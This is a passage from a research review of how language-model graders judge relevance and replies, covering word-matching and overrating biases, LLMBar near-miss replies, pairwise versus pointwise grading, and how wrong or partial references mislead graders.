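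GPT-4's results show how kappa can hide an imbalance between two kinds of error. Out of 100 passages, GPT-4 marked about 53 relevant, 30 of them correctly, and 47 non-relevant, 43 of them correctly. It therefore accepted 23 non-relevant passages and rejected only 4 relevant ones, for a kappa of about 0.47. A grader that also made 27 errors but split them evenly between the two kinds would have a kappa of about 0.40. Both graders agree with people on 73 passages, but kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each grader marks a passage relevant. Chance agreement is about 49% for GPT-4 and 55% for the balanced grader, so GPT-4 gets the higher kappa even though most of its errors are false acceptances. This is one reason to report the two error types separately.

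Word matching is also hard to detect with ordinary test passages. Passages that answer a query tend to share its words, so a grader that relies on shared words will get many of them right. Across all combinations of model and prompt, kappa, which measures agreement with people, had a correlation of −0.68 with the size of the errors in the insertion tests. Graders that agreed more with people were therefore harder to mislead on average, but there were large exceptions. The simplest prompt did well on kappa and badly on the insertion tests.

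### Overrating in four small models

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, looked for the same bias in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They define a passage as overrated when the model gives it a higher label than the human assessor did. Their passages came from TREC's 2019 and 2020 collections, and their prompts were variations of UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Microsoft Bing's relevance grader. The table shows the percentage of passages that each model overrated and underrated when using yes-or-no labels.

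| Model | Overrated, 2019 | Underrated, 2019 | Overrated, 2020 | Underrated, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 37.8 | 3.7 | 44.8 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.8 | 11.1 | 18.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5 | 7.5 | 22.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 20.6 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 2.8 |

If most passages in a collection are non-relevant, even a grader that guesses will overrate more often than it underrates, because there are more passages to overrate. Subtracting the underrating rate from the overrating rate avoids this problem, since the result is how many more passages the grader accepted than people did. In 2019, the difference was 34 percentage points for Gemma but only 8 for Llama, so general inaccuracy, rather than a tendency to overrate, explains much of Llama's error.

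On the four-point scale, the models overrated between 45% and 67% of passages. Most of these errors were small, with non-relevant passages often getting a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3.

Discarding labels that the model was unsure about would catch few of these errors, because the models were also confident when they were wrong. Yu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that each model assigned to the label it chose. On the 2019 passages with four-point labels, Qwen's average was 0.977 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.976 when it wrongly accepted one. Gemma's was slightly higher when it was wrong. With yes-or-no labels, all four models averaged above 0.95 for every type of outcome.

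They also tried pairwise grading, using pairs in which people had rated one passage higher than the other. Each model judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and had to choose a winner both times. The lower-rated passage won both times in only 4% to 10% of pairs. Far more often, the model's choice changed with the order, in as many as 45% of pairs for Qwen. Even when one passage was the best available and the other was not relevant, nearly a third of the verdicts flipped.

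Yu and colleagues treat these contradictions as ties and conclude that the models fail to distinguish the passages by quality. Position bias could also produce this pattern. Both explanations could be true, because a preference for one position is more likely to decide the outcome when the passages seem equally good.

### The goldfish test

Yu and colleagues then separated shared words from shared meaning. They took passages that both the human assessor and the model had labelled non-relevant, and added one sentence to the start of each. They used three versions of the sentence for each query. These are the versions for "do goldfish grow".

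| Added sentence | Answers the query? | Contains its words? |
|---|---|---|
| "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan under suitable conditions." | Yes | No |
| A remark that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | No | Yes |
| "do goldfish grow" | No | Yes, as the whole query |

A grader that reads for meaning should raise the label only for the first sentence, while one that matches words should raise it only for the other two.

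Most models gave passages containing the true answer a 1 or a 2, and rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues take the shortage of 3s as a sign that models undervalue meaning when the query's words are missing. However, each passage consists of one answer followed by unrelated material, which fits the scale's definition of a 2, so the 1s are clearer evidence of a problem.

Gemma rated the remark about word grouping roughly as highly as the true answer, while Qwen mostly labeled it 0.

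Repeating the query had the strongest effect. Gemma gave most of these passages a 3, so it rated a repeated question higher than a correct answer. Mistral and Qwen were less affected. Web pages often use a question as a heading and answer it underneath, so a model may have learned to treat the question as a sign that an answer follows, though the test can't confirm this.

One weakness of the test is the wording of the true answers, which avoid the query's vocabulary and so use phrases such as "orange cyprinids" that a small model may not recognize as goldfish. A model could then give a low label because it didn't understand a word, rather than because it prefers words that match the query. The starting labels were also all 0, so they could only rise, and the researchers didn't add a neutral sentence to check how much any change to the text raises them. Qwen still gave 0s with the word-grouping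 remark, so this second objection is weaker for Qwen.

In a related experiment, Gemini-2.5-Flash rewrote passages while keeping their meaning. Switching between active and passive voice hardly changed the graders' relevance labels, but summarizing consistently lowered them. Expanding a passage raised low labels and could lower high ones. The graders therefore responded to length as well as vocabulary.

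All these results come from small models, short web passages and one family of prompts. Yu and colleagues add that the models may have seen the TREC labels in training, which would make their agreement with people look better than it is.

### Stronger models and doubtful human labels

Overrating persists in larger and newer models, but some of it is due to human error. Benescu and de Jong had GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, grade the same 2019 TREC collection. The human labels averaged 0.79, while GPT-5.1's averaged 1.03 without step-by-step reasoning and 1.23 with it.

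They then reread the 94 cases in which the reasoning version gave a 3 and the human assessor gave a 0, and attributed only five to model error. In one of the other 89, an assessor had labelled a passage irrelevant to the goldfish query even though it gave typical lengths of four to six inches. Two of the five errors look like word matching. The query was "lps laws definition", and the passages defined lipopolysaccharides, a type of molecule abbreviated LPS.

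The researchers reread only the most extreme disagreements, and nobody rechecked the many more passages that moved from 0 to 1. The researchers also knew which label came from the model, and some of their decisions are generous. For a query asking for an example of a monotonic function, they accepted GPT-5.1's label of 3 on a passage that describes a share of something growing "monotonically" from one election to the next. Still, Yu and colleagues used the same collection, so their overrating figures probably include some human mistakes. Such mistakes are less likely to affect the goldfish test, because the model and the assessor had agreed on every starting passage.

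Human error is a weaker explanation when several experts agree. In *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors at Brazil's federal audit court rated the relevance of legal documents to 46 search queries on a scale from 0 to 2. For 360 pairs of query and document, every auditor who gave a label chose "irrelevant". GPT-5-mini gave the same label to 51% to 53% of these pairs, depending on the prompt, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for about 77%. A 1 covers documents on a related subject, so many of the disagreements may be by a single point. The auditors could also see each document's title and summary, while the models received only its text.

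Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, tested whole Wikipedia articles and found a different balance of errors. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 70% of the non-relevant articles that search systems had ranked in their combined top 100, and 52% of those at ranks 700 to 800. GPT-4.1-mini accepted only 22% and 12%. But it also accepted just 61% of the relevant articles, against Llama's 90%, so much of its advantage came from being stricter about everything. (These figures are for the 2009 collection, and those for 2010 are similar.)

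Saha and colleagues dispute that shared words cause these errors. Among the top-ranked non-relevant articles, Llama's estimated probability of relevance correlated only weakly (0.26 to 0.28) with the article's BM25 word-matching score. But those articles ranked highly partly because they matched the query, and a correlation shrinks when every item scores fairly high. The insertion tests are better evidence of cause because they change the words and leave the rest of the passage unchanged. They show that shared words can mislead a grader, but the Wikipedia result suggests that shared words explain only some of the errors on ordinary documents. Closeness of topic could explain some of the others, as it does in question answering.

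### Ranking whole search systems

Despite these errors, graders can often tell which search system is better. Researchers test this by scoring a group of systems twice, once with human labels and once with a model's, and comparing the two rankings. The usual measure is Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings score 1. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs, so a tau of 0.92 means that about four pairs have swapped places.

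Fernandes and colleagues ranked fifteen systems this way. GPT-5-mini had rated nearly half of the unanimously irrelevant documents at least somewhat relevant, yet its labels produced a tau of 0.90 to 0.92 on nDCG@10. This measure gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the results. Two of the four human experts, whose labels covered fewer pairs, reached only 0.54 on their own. GPT-5-mini's tau was lower, at 0.83, when systems were scored by the share of relevant documents in the top ten. Eight of the fifteen systems were versions of BM25, so the group was less varied than its size suggests.

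TREC's 2025 evaluation of retrieval-augmented generation gave a similar result with more systems. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared NIST's labels with those of a group of models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaged over 22 queries, the two sets of labels ranked 46 search entries in much the same order, with the same two at the top. The rankings matched less closely on individual queries. In a separate task, research groups submitted their own automatic labels, and the best reached agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the human assessors.

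Older collections show the same gap between agreement on single labels and agreement on whole rankings. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.42 to 0.50 between UMBRELA and TREC's assessors over five years of data. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) collected 42 sets of model-made labels and found that many of the sets ranked systems consistently, even though some gave documents much higher relevance labels than others.

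Grading too generously does little harm to a ranking of search engines if every engine benefits equally, and averaging over many queries reduces the effect of isolated mistakes. But averaging does not remove errors that favour one kind of engine. A grader that rewards shared words, for example, would give an undeserved advantage to a search engine that matches words. Even when the ranking is good, the individual labels may not be safe to use for training a search engine or filtering its results.

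Agreement can also depend on including systems that are easy to tell apart. Saha and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which tau fell to around 0.51 when researchers compared only the 20 best systems. At that level, ranking systems by the model's labels instead of human labels reverses the order of about a quarter of the pairs.

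## Do graders prefer a good answer to the wrong question?

Outside relevance grading, graders mostly judge replies to a user's instruction, where a hard negative can be a good reply to a slightly different instruction. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a test set with many such replies. Each of its 419 items has an instruction and two replies, only one of which follows the instruction, and the grader has to pick the better reply.

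Earlier test sets relied on people's preferences, which are often a matter of taste. For example, one instruction asked for a yes-or-no question, and a question about having lunch was labelled correct over one about attending a meeting. Annotators agreed with each other on only 66% of pairs in one set and 63% in another, when guessing would give 50%. Zeng and colleagues kept only pairs in which they judged one reply objectively better.

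### How LLMBar makes a near miss

Zeng and colleagues call the last four of LLMBar's five sets "adversarial" because they designed those sets to be hard, though no outside attacker is involved.

| Set | Pairs | Where the wrong reply comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | Existing preference datasets, after filtering and correction by hand |
| Neighbor | 134 | A reply to a similar instruction in the same dataset |
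| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's reply to an altered instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4, told to write something that looks right but doesn't help |
| Manual | 46 | The researchers themselves |

The wrong replies in the Neighbor set are the most like hard negatives. To make one, Zeng and colleagues start with an instruction I from a dataset D of instructions and replies. The similarity of two instructions, sim, comes from an embedding model, the kind of neural network that dense retrievers use. The software then picks a neighbour, I′:

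I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), over all I″ in D with sim(I, I″) < ε

I′ is the instruction most similar to I among those whose similarity is below a threshold, ε. Without the threshold, the search could return a paraphrase of I, and a good reply to a paraphrase is also a good reply to I.

In an invented example, the instruction is "Write a one-sentence thank-you note for a birthday present" and the similarity threshold is 0.95. The search skips "Write a one-line thank-you for a birthday gift" because its similarity, 0.97, is above the threshold. Of the remaining two, it picks "How do I write a good thank-you note?" (0.88) because it is closer to the instruction than "Write a poem about birthdays" (0.60).

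A weak model, a version of LLaMA-7B, replies to the real instruction with "Thank you for the scarf, I wear it every day." The reply to the neighbouring instruction comes from the dataset and was written by a stronger model or a person. It might be a polished paragraph about naming the gift, describing how you will use it and closing warmly, which is good advice but not a thank-you note. The grader receives the real instruction and both replies, but not the how-to question that the second reply answers.

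One real item asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The right reply is just "96", and the wrong one explains the general formula, 6s². (LLaMA-7B had actually answered 144, which the researchers corrected by hand.)

Zeng and colleagues then filtered out the easy pairs. Four graders based on ChatGPT compared the two replies in both orders, and the researchers discarded a pair if most of its eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. To test the final labels, they gave each of 80 items to two experts who had not worked on it, and the experts agreed with each other on 94% of the items.

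### How often graders choose the near miss

With a plain prompt that asked only for the better reply, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of Natural pairs but only 64.2% of Neighbor pairs. It scored between 75% and 77% on the other three sets. Each figure is an average over both orders of the replies.

Position bias explains few of the Neighbor errors, because GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 89.6% of the pairs. Together with its accuracy, this implies that it chose the wrong reply both times for about 31% of pairs.

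ChatGPT chose correctly in only 17.9% of Neighbor pairs, which is unsurprising because the filter kept the pairs that misled it. But Llama 2 70B, which wasn't used in the filtering, still scored only 19.0%. Random guessing would give 50%, so both models systematically preferred the wrong reply.

Because of the filter, these scores don't estimate how often graders make this mistake in everyday use. They are more useful for comparing graders or prompts. For example, a more detailed prompt raised GPT-4's Neighbor score to 85.4%.

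Some recent models do much better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, report that GLM-5.1 chose correctly in 90.0% of all 419 pairs, compared with about 76% for GPT-4 in 2023 (the average of its five scores, weighted by set size). Even if all of GLM-5.1's errors were on the adversarial pairs, its accuracy on those would be about 87%. Qwen3-32B scored only 67.8% on the full set. In *VERA* (2026), graders with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained specifically for grading, scored 65.0% and 70.2% on the adversarial sets.

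*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar test without the filter. A language model made slightly altered versions of each of 495 real user prompts, and the grader had to pick a good reply to the original prompt over three replies to the altered ones. Guessing would give 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.5%, Claude Opus 4 86.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 92.1%. These results are a better guide to how often such replies mislead a grader when the easy cases are left in. Some items may be mislabelled, since Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand but not every item.

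Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model (a grader trained to output a number instead of text), scored 98.4%, higher than any of the general-purpose models. This suggests that a model with suitable training can easily detect near misses of this kind.

### Does comparing two replies make distraction worse?

LLMBar's standard test is pairwise, so the format might contribute to the errors. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* by making replies more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing their content. Four open models, two Llama and two Qwen, graded the replies.

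One experiment used six models' replies to the open-ended questions in the MT-Bench benchmark. Each grader judged a pair of replies, another model rewrote the losing reply in one of the three styles, and the grader judged the pair again. The rewritten reply then won in about 35% of cases when the grader compared the two replies directly, but in only 9% when it scored each reply separately. All three styles had nearly the same effect.

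A changed verdict isn't necessarily an error, because the questions have no single right answer and the original verdict may have been wrong. The researchers didn't include a neutral rewrite to show how often rewording alone changes the verdict. The low pointwise figure could also reflect insensitivity, since a grader that gave every reply the same score would never change a verdict.

Their other experiment addresses most of these doubts. It used 400 instructions, each with three formatting rules that software can check, such as "exactly three paragraphs". The researchers told the graders to consider only those rules. When two replies followed every rule and differed only in style, pointwise scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but pairwise graders declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties.

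The researchers then paired a compliant reply with a more assertive one that broke some of the rules. When the assertive reply broke one or two rules, pairwise accuracy was much lower than in the same test without the assertive rewrite, while pointwise accuracy stayed steady. Pointwise scoring was therefore sensitive enough to detect broken rules.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already compared the two formats on LLMBar and on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on the Neighbor set and of agreement with people on MT-Bench. (The Neighbor figures for GPT-4o are calculated from its total and its scores on the other sets.)

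| Grader | Neighbor, pointwise | Neighbor, pairwise | MT-Bench, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.3 | 34.3 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.6 | 62.7 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 79.9 | 76.1 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 84.3 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Pointwise grading did better than pairwise grading on the near misses but worse on ordinary replies. Its advantage on Neighbor was small for the two stronger models, at five of 134 pairs for GPT-4 and three for GPT-4o.

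LLMBar's filter may also exaggerate this advantage. The ChatGPT graders that selected the items compared answers in pairs, so the remaining items are ones on which pairwise grading had failed. This bias is probably worst for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which belongs to the same family as the filtering model.

The MT-Bench comparison has the opposite problem. Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores there, which often tie, whereas on LLMBar they averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability. When they used averaged scores on 358 other ordinary pairs, pairwise grading still did better for all four models, by about 4 to 12 points.

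### What a comparison adds and what a single score loses

Jeong and colleagues explain the difference with a job interview. An interviewer who meets two engineers together may choose the more fluent speaker over the better engineer, because fluency is easy to compare. Interviewing them separately keeps the interviewer's attention on what the job requires.

They asked a pairwise grader to list each reply's strengths and weaknesses before choosing, then read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the grader had correctly described what was wrong with the reply it chose. In those cases, it had evidently identified the flaw but given it too little weight. The analysis covers only pairwise verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the same model would weigh the flaw properly when scoring a single reply.

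Comparing two replies helps when they are well matched. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) argues that, in training graders, a pair of replies that differ only in whether they meet a criterion isolates the feature that should decide the grade, which a single reply can't do. A Neighbor pair is badly matched. The thank-you note and the paragraph of advice differ not only in whether they do what the user asked, but also in length, detail and writer, so comparing them draws attention to differences that shouldn't count.

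Pointwise grading, which scores each reply separately, loses small differences in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade 7,000 pairs of replies to real user prompts both pointwise and pairwise. In pointwise grading, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and 59.8% of pairs tied. In pairwise grading, where it compared the two replies directly, 3.9% of pairs tied.

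If each tie counts as half right, agreement with the reference labels rose from 60.5% with single scores to 80.6% with pairwise comparisons. Most of the gain came from pairs that single scores had tied. When the reference labels favoured one reply in such a pair, the pairwise comparison picked that reply 78.5% of the time. The overall figures are somewhat inflated because 500 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful reply that was easy to reject.

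These were ordinary replies, so the result doesn't conflict with the experiments on distraction. But it means a developer who switches to single scores to avoid distraction may lose the ability to choose between two decent replies.

Not every pairwise preference reflects a real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave pairs of replies average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, with no statistically significant preference. When the models had to compare the same replies, they still picked winners, but their pick often changed when they repeated the comparison.

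Zeng and colleagues' results for GPT-4 show the trade-off on near misses. When GPT-4 scored each Neighbor reply alone from 0 to 9, its accuracy was 63.8%, almost the same as the 64.2% it reached when comparing replies. But the two methods produced different outcomes, which can be worked out from the published accuracy, tie and consistency rates.

| GPT-4, plain prompt, Neighbor pairs | Right reply wins | No clear winner | Wrong reply wins |
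|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, both orders | 59% | 10% | 31% |
| Pointwise | 48% | 32% | 20% |

In the pairwise row, "no clear winner" means that the verdict changed with the order of the replies, and in the pointwise row it means equal scores. The near miss won outright less often under pointwise grading, but so did the right reply. Which method is better depends on how ties are handled. A developer who uses the grades to choose training data can discard tied pairs, but software that has to send one reply to a user must still choose between them.

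A grader that has learned the wrong preferences can still choose the wrong reply when it scores each reply separately. In LLMBar's tests, two reward models that score replies this way chose the right one in only 17.9% and 38.1% of Neighbor pairs.

### Is it the topic or the polish?

A near miss could win because it is close to the topic or because it is better written. In the Neighbor set it usually has both advantages, since Zeng and colleagues deliberately had a stronger model write the wrong reply. A grader would do very badly on this set if it ignored the instruction and always picked the more polished text, but also if it understood polish and confused neighbouring topics, so the score alone doesn't show which mistake it made.

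Length is also a confounding factor. In one Manual item, the question is what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The right reply is a single sentence stating that there was an independence referendum. The wrong one is a long paragraph about the region's location, language, economy and independence movement that never mentions the referendum. A grader could prefer this hard negative because it is close to the topic, because it is much longer or because it is more detailed.

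Tripathi and colleagues changed only the style of replies, so their 35% and 9% figures measure the effect of polish. These figures don't show that pairwise grading makes graders more likely to accept an answer to the wrong question.

The wrong replies in the GPTOut set are polished, but they address the real instruction rather than a neighbouring one. In Jeong and colleagues' results, pointwise grading had no advantage on this set. GPT-4 scored 74.5% in both formats, and the other three models in the table did slightly better with pairwise grading. If polish alone made comparisons harder, pointwise grading should have done better here too, so this hints that answering a neighbouring instruction also matters. But GPTOut has only 47 pairs, and the differences between formats amount to one or two of them.

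Having the same model write both replies removes much of the difference in style. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) does this for 350 difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, pairing a right and a wrong answer from GPT-4o to each question. Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. Graders can therefore fail even when the replies are similar in style, but *JudgeBench* tests them on subtle errors of fact and logic in replies to the right question.

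Tan and colleagues argue that a grader should check first whether a reply follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. They would rank "Barcelona" above "1+1=2" as a reply to "What is the capital of Spain?" because "Barcelona" attempts an answer. By this standard, the paragraph of advice should rank below the thank-you note, however well written the advice is.

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) separates content from style more directly, using a test with three good and three bad replies to each prompt. Each group has a concise reply, a detailed one, and a detailed one with headings and lists. The test pairs every good reply with every bad one, so the bad reply has the more elaborate style in some of the nine comparisons and the good reply has it in others.

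LLMBar could use the same approach, with weak and strong writers each replying to the real instruction and to its neighbour. It would also need replies to unrelated instructions, like the unrelated distractors in question answering. If graders chose the reply to the neighbouring instruction more often than an equally polished but unrelated one, closeness of topic would be the cause. If they still chose it over the reply to the real instruction when the same model had written both at equal length, polish could not fully explain their choice.

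## What happens when misleading material is placed beside the answer being graded?

In LLMBar, the misleading text was the answer itself. Other experiments leave the graded answer alone and change the source, reference answer or background notes beside it. They have found two opposite failures. Graders sometimes flag correct text because the supplied material doesn't support it, and in other tests they disregard a reference that their instructions tell them to follow.

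### A wrong source and a buried one

Kumar and colleagues, whose example about the cost of a second storey appeared earlier, used seven public datasets and varied only what the grader saw. Their main grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The right source helped it a great deal. On 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, the grader's balanced accuracy was 0.575 without the document and 0.795 with it. (Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, so guessing scores 0.5.)

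To test the effect of a wrong source, the researchers used RAGTruth, a collection of answers from RAG systems in which people have marked the errors. They took 250 answers with errors and 50 without, and gave the grader a length-matched source from a different item in the same task for each answer.

| Source shown to the grader | Marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
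| None | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another item's source | 76% | 20.9 |
| The true source | 92% | 7.5 |

The false-alarm counts are high partly because the grader read each answer three times and the researchers counted a complaint if it came up in any reading.

The wrong source helped the grader find more errors, which can happen simply because the grader flags more text. Suppose the second-storey answer were placed beside passages about pruning roses. The passages would not support anything in the answer, so a grader that looks for support would flag more of it. Some of the extra flags would fall on sentences that people had marked as errors, even though the rose passages contain no information about which sentences are wrong. A grader that flagged every sentence would find every error. The true source also raised the share of errors found, but it cut false alarms by about 40%.

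Kumar and colleagues predicted that giving the grader the wrong source, rather than no source, would change the share of errors it found by at most three points. The share rose by 15 points, so their later claim that wrong material produces more accusations "without finding more errors" doesn't match this result.

The error-finding column is also less certain than the false-alarm column. The researchers used a small language model to decide whether a complaint pointed at a marked error, and no person checked its decisions. A stricter rule based on quoted text gave different results in a larger run, where the grader found 95% of errors without a source and 92% with the true one. Counting false alarms doesn't require this matching, because every complaint about an error-free answer is wrong. One flaw in the false-alarm column is that the figure of 12.4 comes from 100 error-free answers instead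 of 50.

The researchers didn't choose the wrong source to be close to the answer's topic, so it is an unrelated distractor. A hard negative used as the source, such as passages about the cost of a garage extension, might do more harm by seeming to contradict the answer, or less by supporting some of its general statements, but this experiment can't show which.

Adding irrelevant documents alongside the true source did much less damage than replacing the source. The grader found 92.3% of marked errors with the true source alone, 90.3% with two irrelevant documents added, 88.7% with five and 87.3% with ten. Kumar and colleagues had expected ten documents to remove at least half of the benefit of having a source, but 85% of it remained. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that a misleading passage did little harm to GPT-3.5 Turbo's question answering as long as the prompt also included supporting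 text. However, Kumar and colleagues again added only irrelevant documents, and a source placed among hard negatives might be harder to use.

Giving a grader the right source, with nothing added, doesn't guarantee a good verdict. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers based on supplied material, as in RAG and summarization. The grader must pick the better answer in each pair by applying criteria in a fixed order. According to Salesforce, where the benchmark originated, the grader first considers whether the material contains an answer, to decide if a refusal is justified, and then whether the answers are factual. It considers completeness only if the two answers are equally factual.

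The best model tested, OpenAI's o1, reached about 55% "consistent accuracy", which counts a verdict only if it is right in both orders of the two answers. Guessing would score about 25%. o1 is now several generations old. Because every item includes the supporting material, the score also doesn't show how much that material helped or hindered. The criteria may have caused as much difficulty as the passages. For example, in the opening example, a grader has to prefer "the passages do not name the film" over a confident, detailed answer when the passages don't name it.

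All of Kumar and colleagues' results warrant some caution. The three authors work at a company, Hosho, and most of their experiments used one main grader. They wrote down 83 predictions before the relevant runs, but stored them in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't verify when they were written. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the threshold set in advance and 50 went in the predicted direction. To their credit, they report every failure, but their measurements deserve more weight than the theory behind them. The wrong-source experiment was also run only once, with one language-model grader.

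### How a correct reference can cause false alarms

The supplied material doesn't have to be wrong to mislead. Kumar and colleagues also used FRANK, a collection of news summaries in which people have labelled each sentence as accurate or not. Every article comes with a reference summary written by a person. The grader checked 310 summaries under four conditions. (The 95% in the third row is calculated from the published balanced accuracy and false-alarm rate.)

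| Shown beside the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The article made the grader much more selective. Adding the reference summary raised false alarms from 31% to 70% of correct sentences, even though the reference was accurate and the grader still had the article. Two further runs gave almost the same balanced accuracy.

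The likely reason is that a summary leaves things out. Suppose an article reports that a council approved a £12 million bridge by nine votes to four, and the reference summary mentions the cost but not the vote. If the graded summary gives the vote correctly, a grader that checks mainly against the reference will flag that sentence as unsupported even though the article supports it, so the reference works like a hard negative for that sentence.

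This doesn't explain why the grader would rely on the reference when it also had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in an article. They didn't test this, but when the grader had both texts, its false-alarm rate was closer to its rate with the reference alone than to its rate with the article alone.

The problem disappears when a question has only one right answer. One test used 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from HaluEval, a collection of questions with supporting passages. When the grader was given only the question and one answer, its balanced accuracy was 0.645. Adding the supporting passage raised this to 0.852, and adding the reference answer instead raised it to 0.919. Providing both the passage and the reference answer improved accuracy by 0.051 over the passage alone.

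Part of the reference's advantage here comes from correct answers repeating it, which makes them easy to pass. The share of wrong answers caught, a fairer comparison, was 88% with the reference and 85% with the passage. A news summary that differs from its reference may be just as good, whereas any answer to the song question other than "Honeysuckle Rose" is wrong.

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a related trade-off across a wider range of tasks. They gave six models pairs of replies from 12 kinds of task, such as coding and translation, and had the models score each reply with and without a reference. On 1,056 ordinary pairs, references raised accuracy for all six models, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The researchers then changed the weaker replies to exploit the supplied material. On these pairs, references lowered accuracy for all six, by 0.2 to 4.5 points.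 The pattern was similar for rubrics, except that they also slightly lowered one model's accuracy on ordinary pairs.

Most of these losses are small. Five of the six models lost less than two points when given a reference, and one point is about eleven pairs. The altered replies were also harder to judge without a reference. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy without one was 69.2% on the ordinary pairs and 59.7% on the altered pairs, and adding the reference lowered its accuracy on the altered pairs by another 1.7 points. Because the replies were altered deliberately, the experiment shows that a reference can hurt accuracy but not how often it does in normal use.

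In a smaller set of harder tasks, Li and colleagues describe a "solution fixation bias", in which a grader prefers replies that resemble the reference and penalizes valid ones that use a different approach. They also found that in role-played dialogues with up to 20 planted faults, a grader that checked every criterion in one pass reported no more than about 15. Checking one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the grader then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none.

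### When graders overrule the reference

Another of Kumar and colleagues' results points towards the opposite failure, in which the grader rejects correct answers. The HaluEval grader flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw both the question and the answer, compared with 20% when it saw the answer alone. Its balanced accuracy was also higher without the question (0.790 instead of 0.645), although the researchers had expected it to be lower. They suggest that the question prompted the model to come up with its own answer, which it then used as a reference. This explanation is tentative because the prompts for the two conditions also differed in wording.

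Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested what happens when a grader's own answer and the reference disagree. They took up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets and replaced the reference with a different answer. In a random swap, the new reference was another answer of the same general type, such as a person or a number, from the same dataset. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer.

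One question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference was Shere Khan, and the random swap replaced it with Bing Russell, an American actor. The researchers also had a model write a full-sentence answer to match each reference. Pairing each answer with each reference gave four combinations per question. The right verdict was "correct" if the answer matched the reference shown and "incorrect" otherwise, so a grader given Bing Russell as the reference should accept "Mowgli's main enemy in The Jungle Book is Bing Russell".

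Many graders rejected matching answers. For six of the thirteen graders, the table gives the percentage of these answers each accepted on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

| Grader | Original reference | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.5 | 26.8 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.7 | 50.3 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.4 | 54.3 | 98.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.9 | 50.6 | 96.0 |
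| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.4 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.6 |

The failure was worst on SciQ, a set of school science questions. Across all four combinations, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% after random swaps. The accuracy of GPT-5, a strong model from 2025, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

A grader can also overrule a reference by accepting a true answer that contradicts it, such as "Shere Khan" when the reference is Bing Russell. Qwen-3-4B-think, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering, made this mistake far more often than it rejected answers that matched a false reference. On SciQ with random swaps, it accepted 93% of the answers that matched the false reference, but also 76% of the true answers, which it should have rejected.

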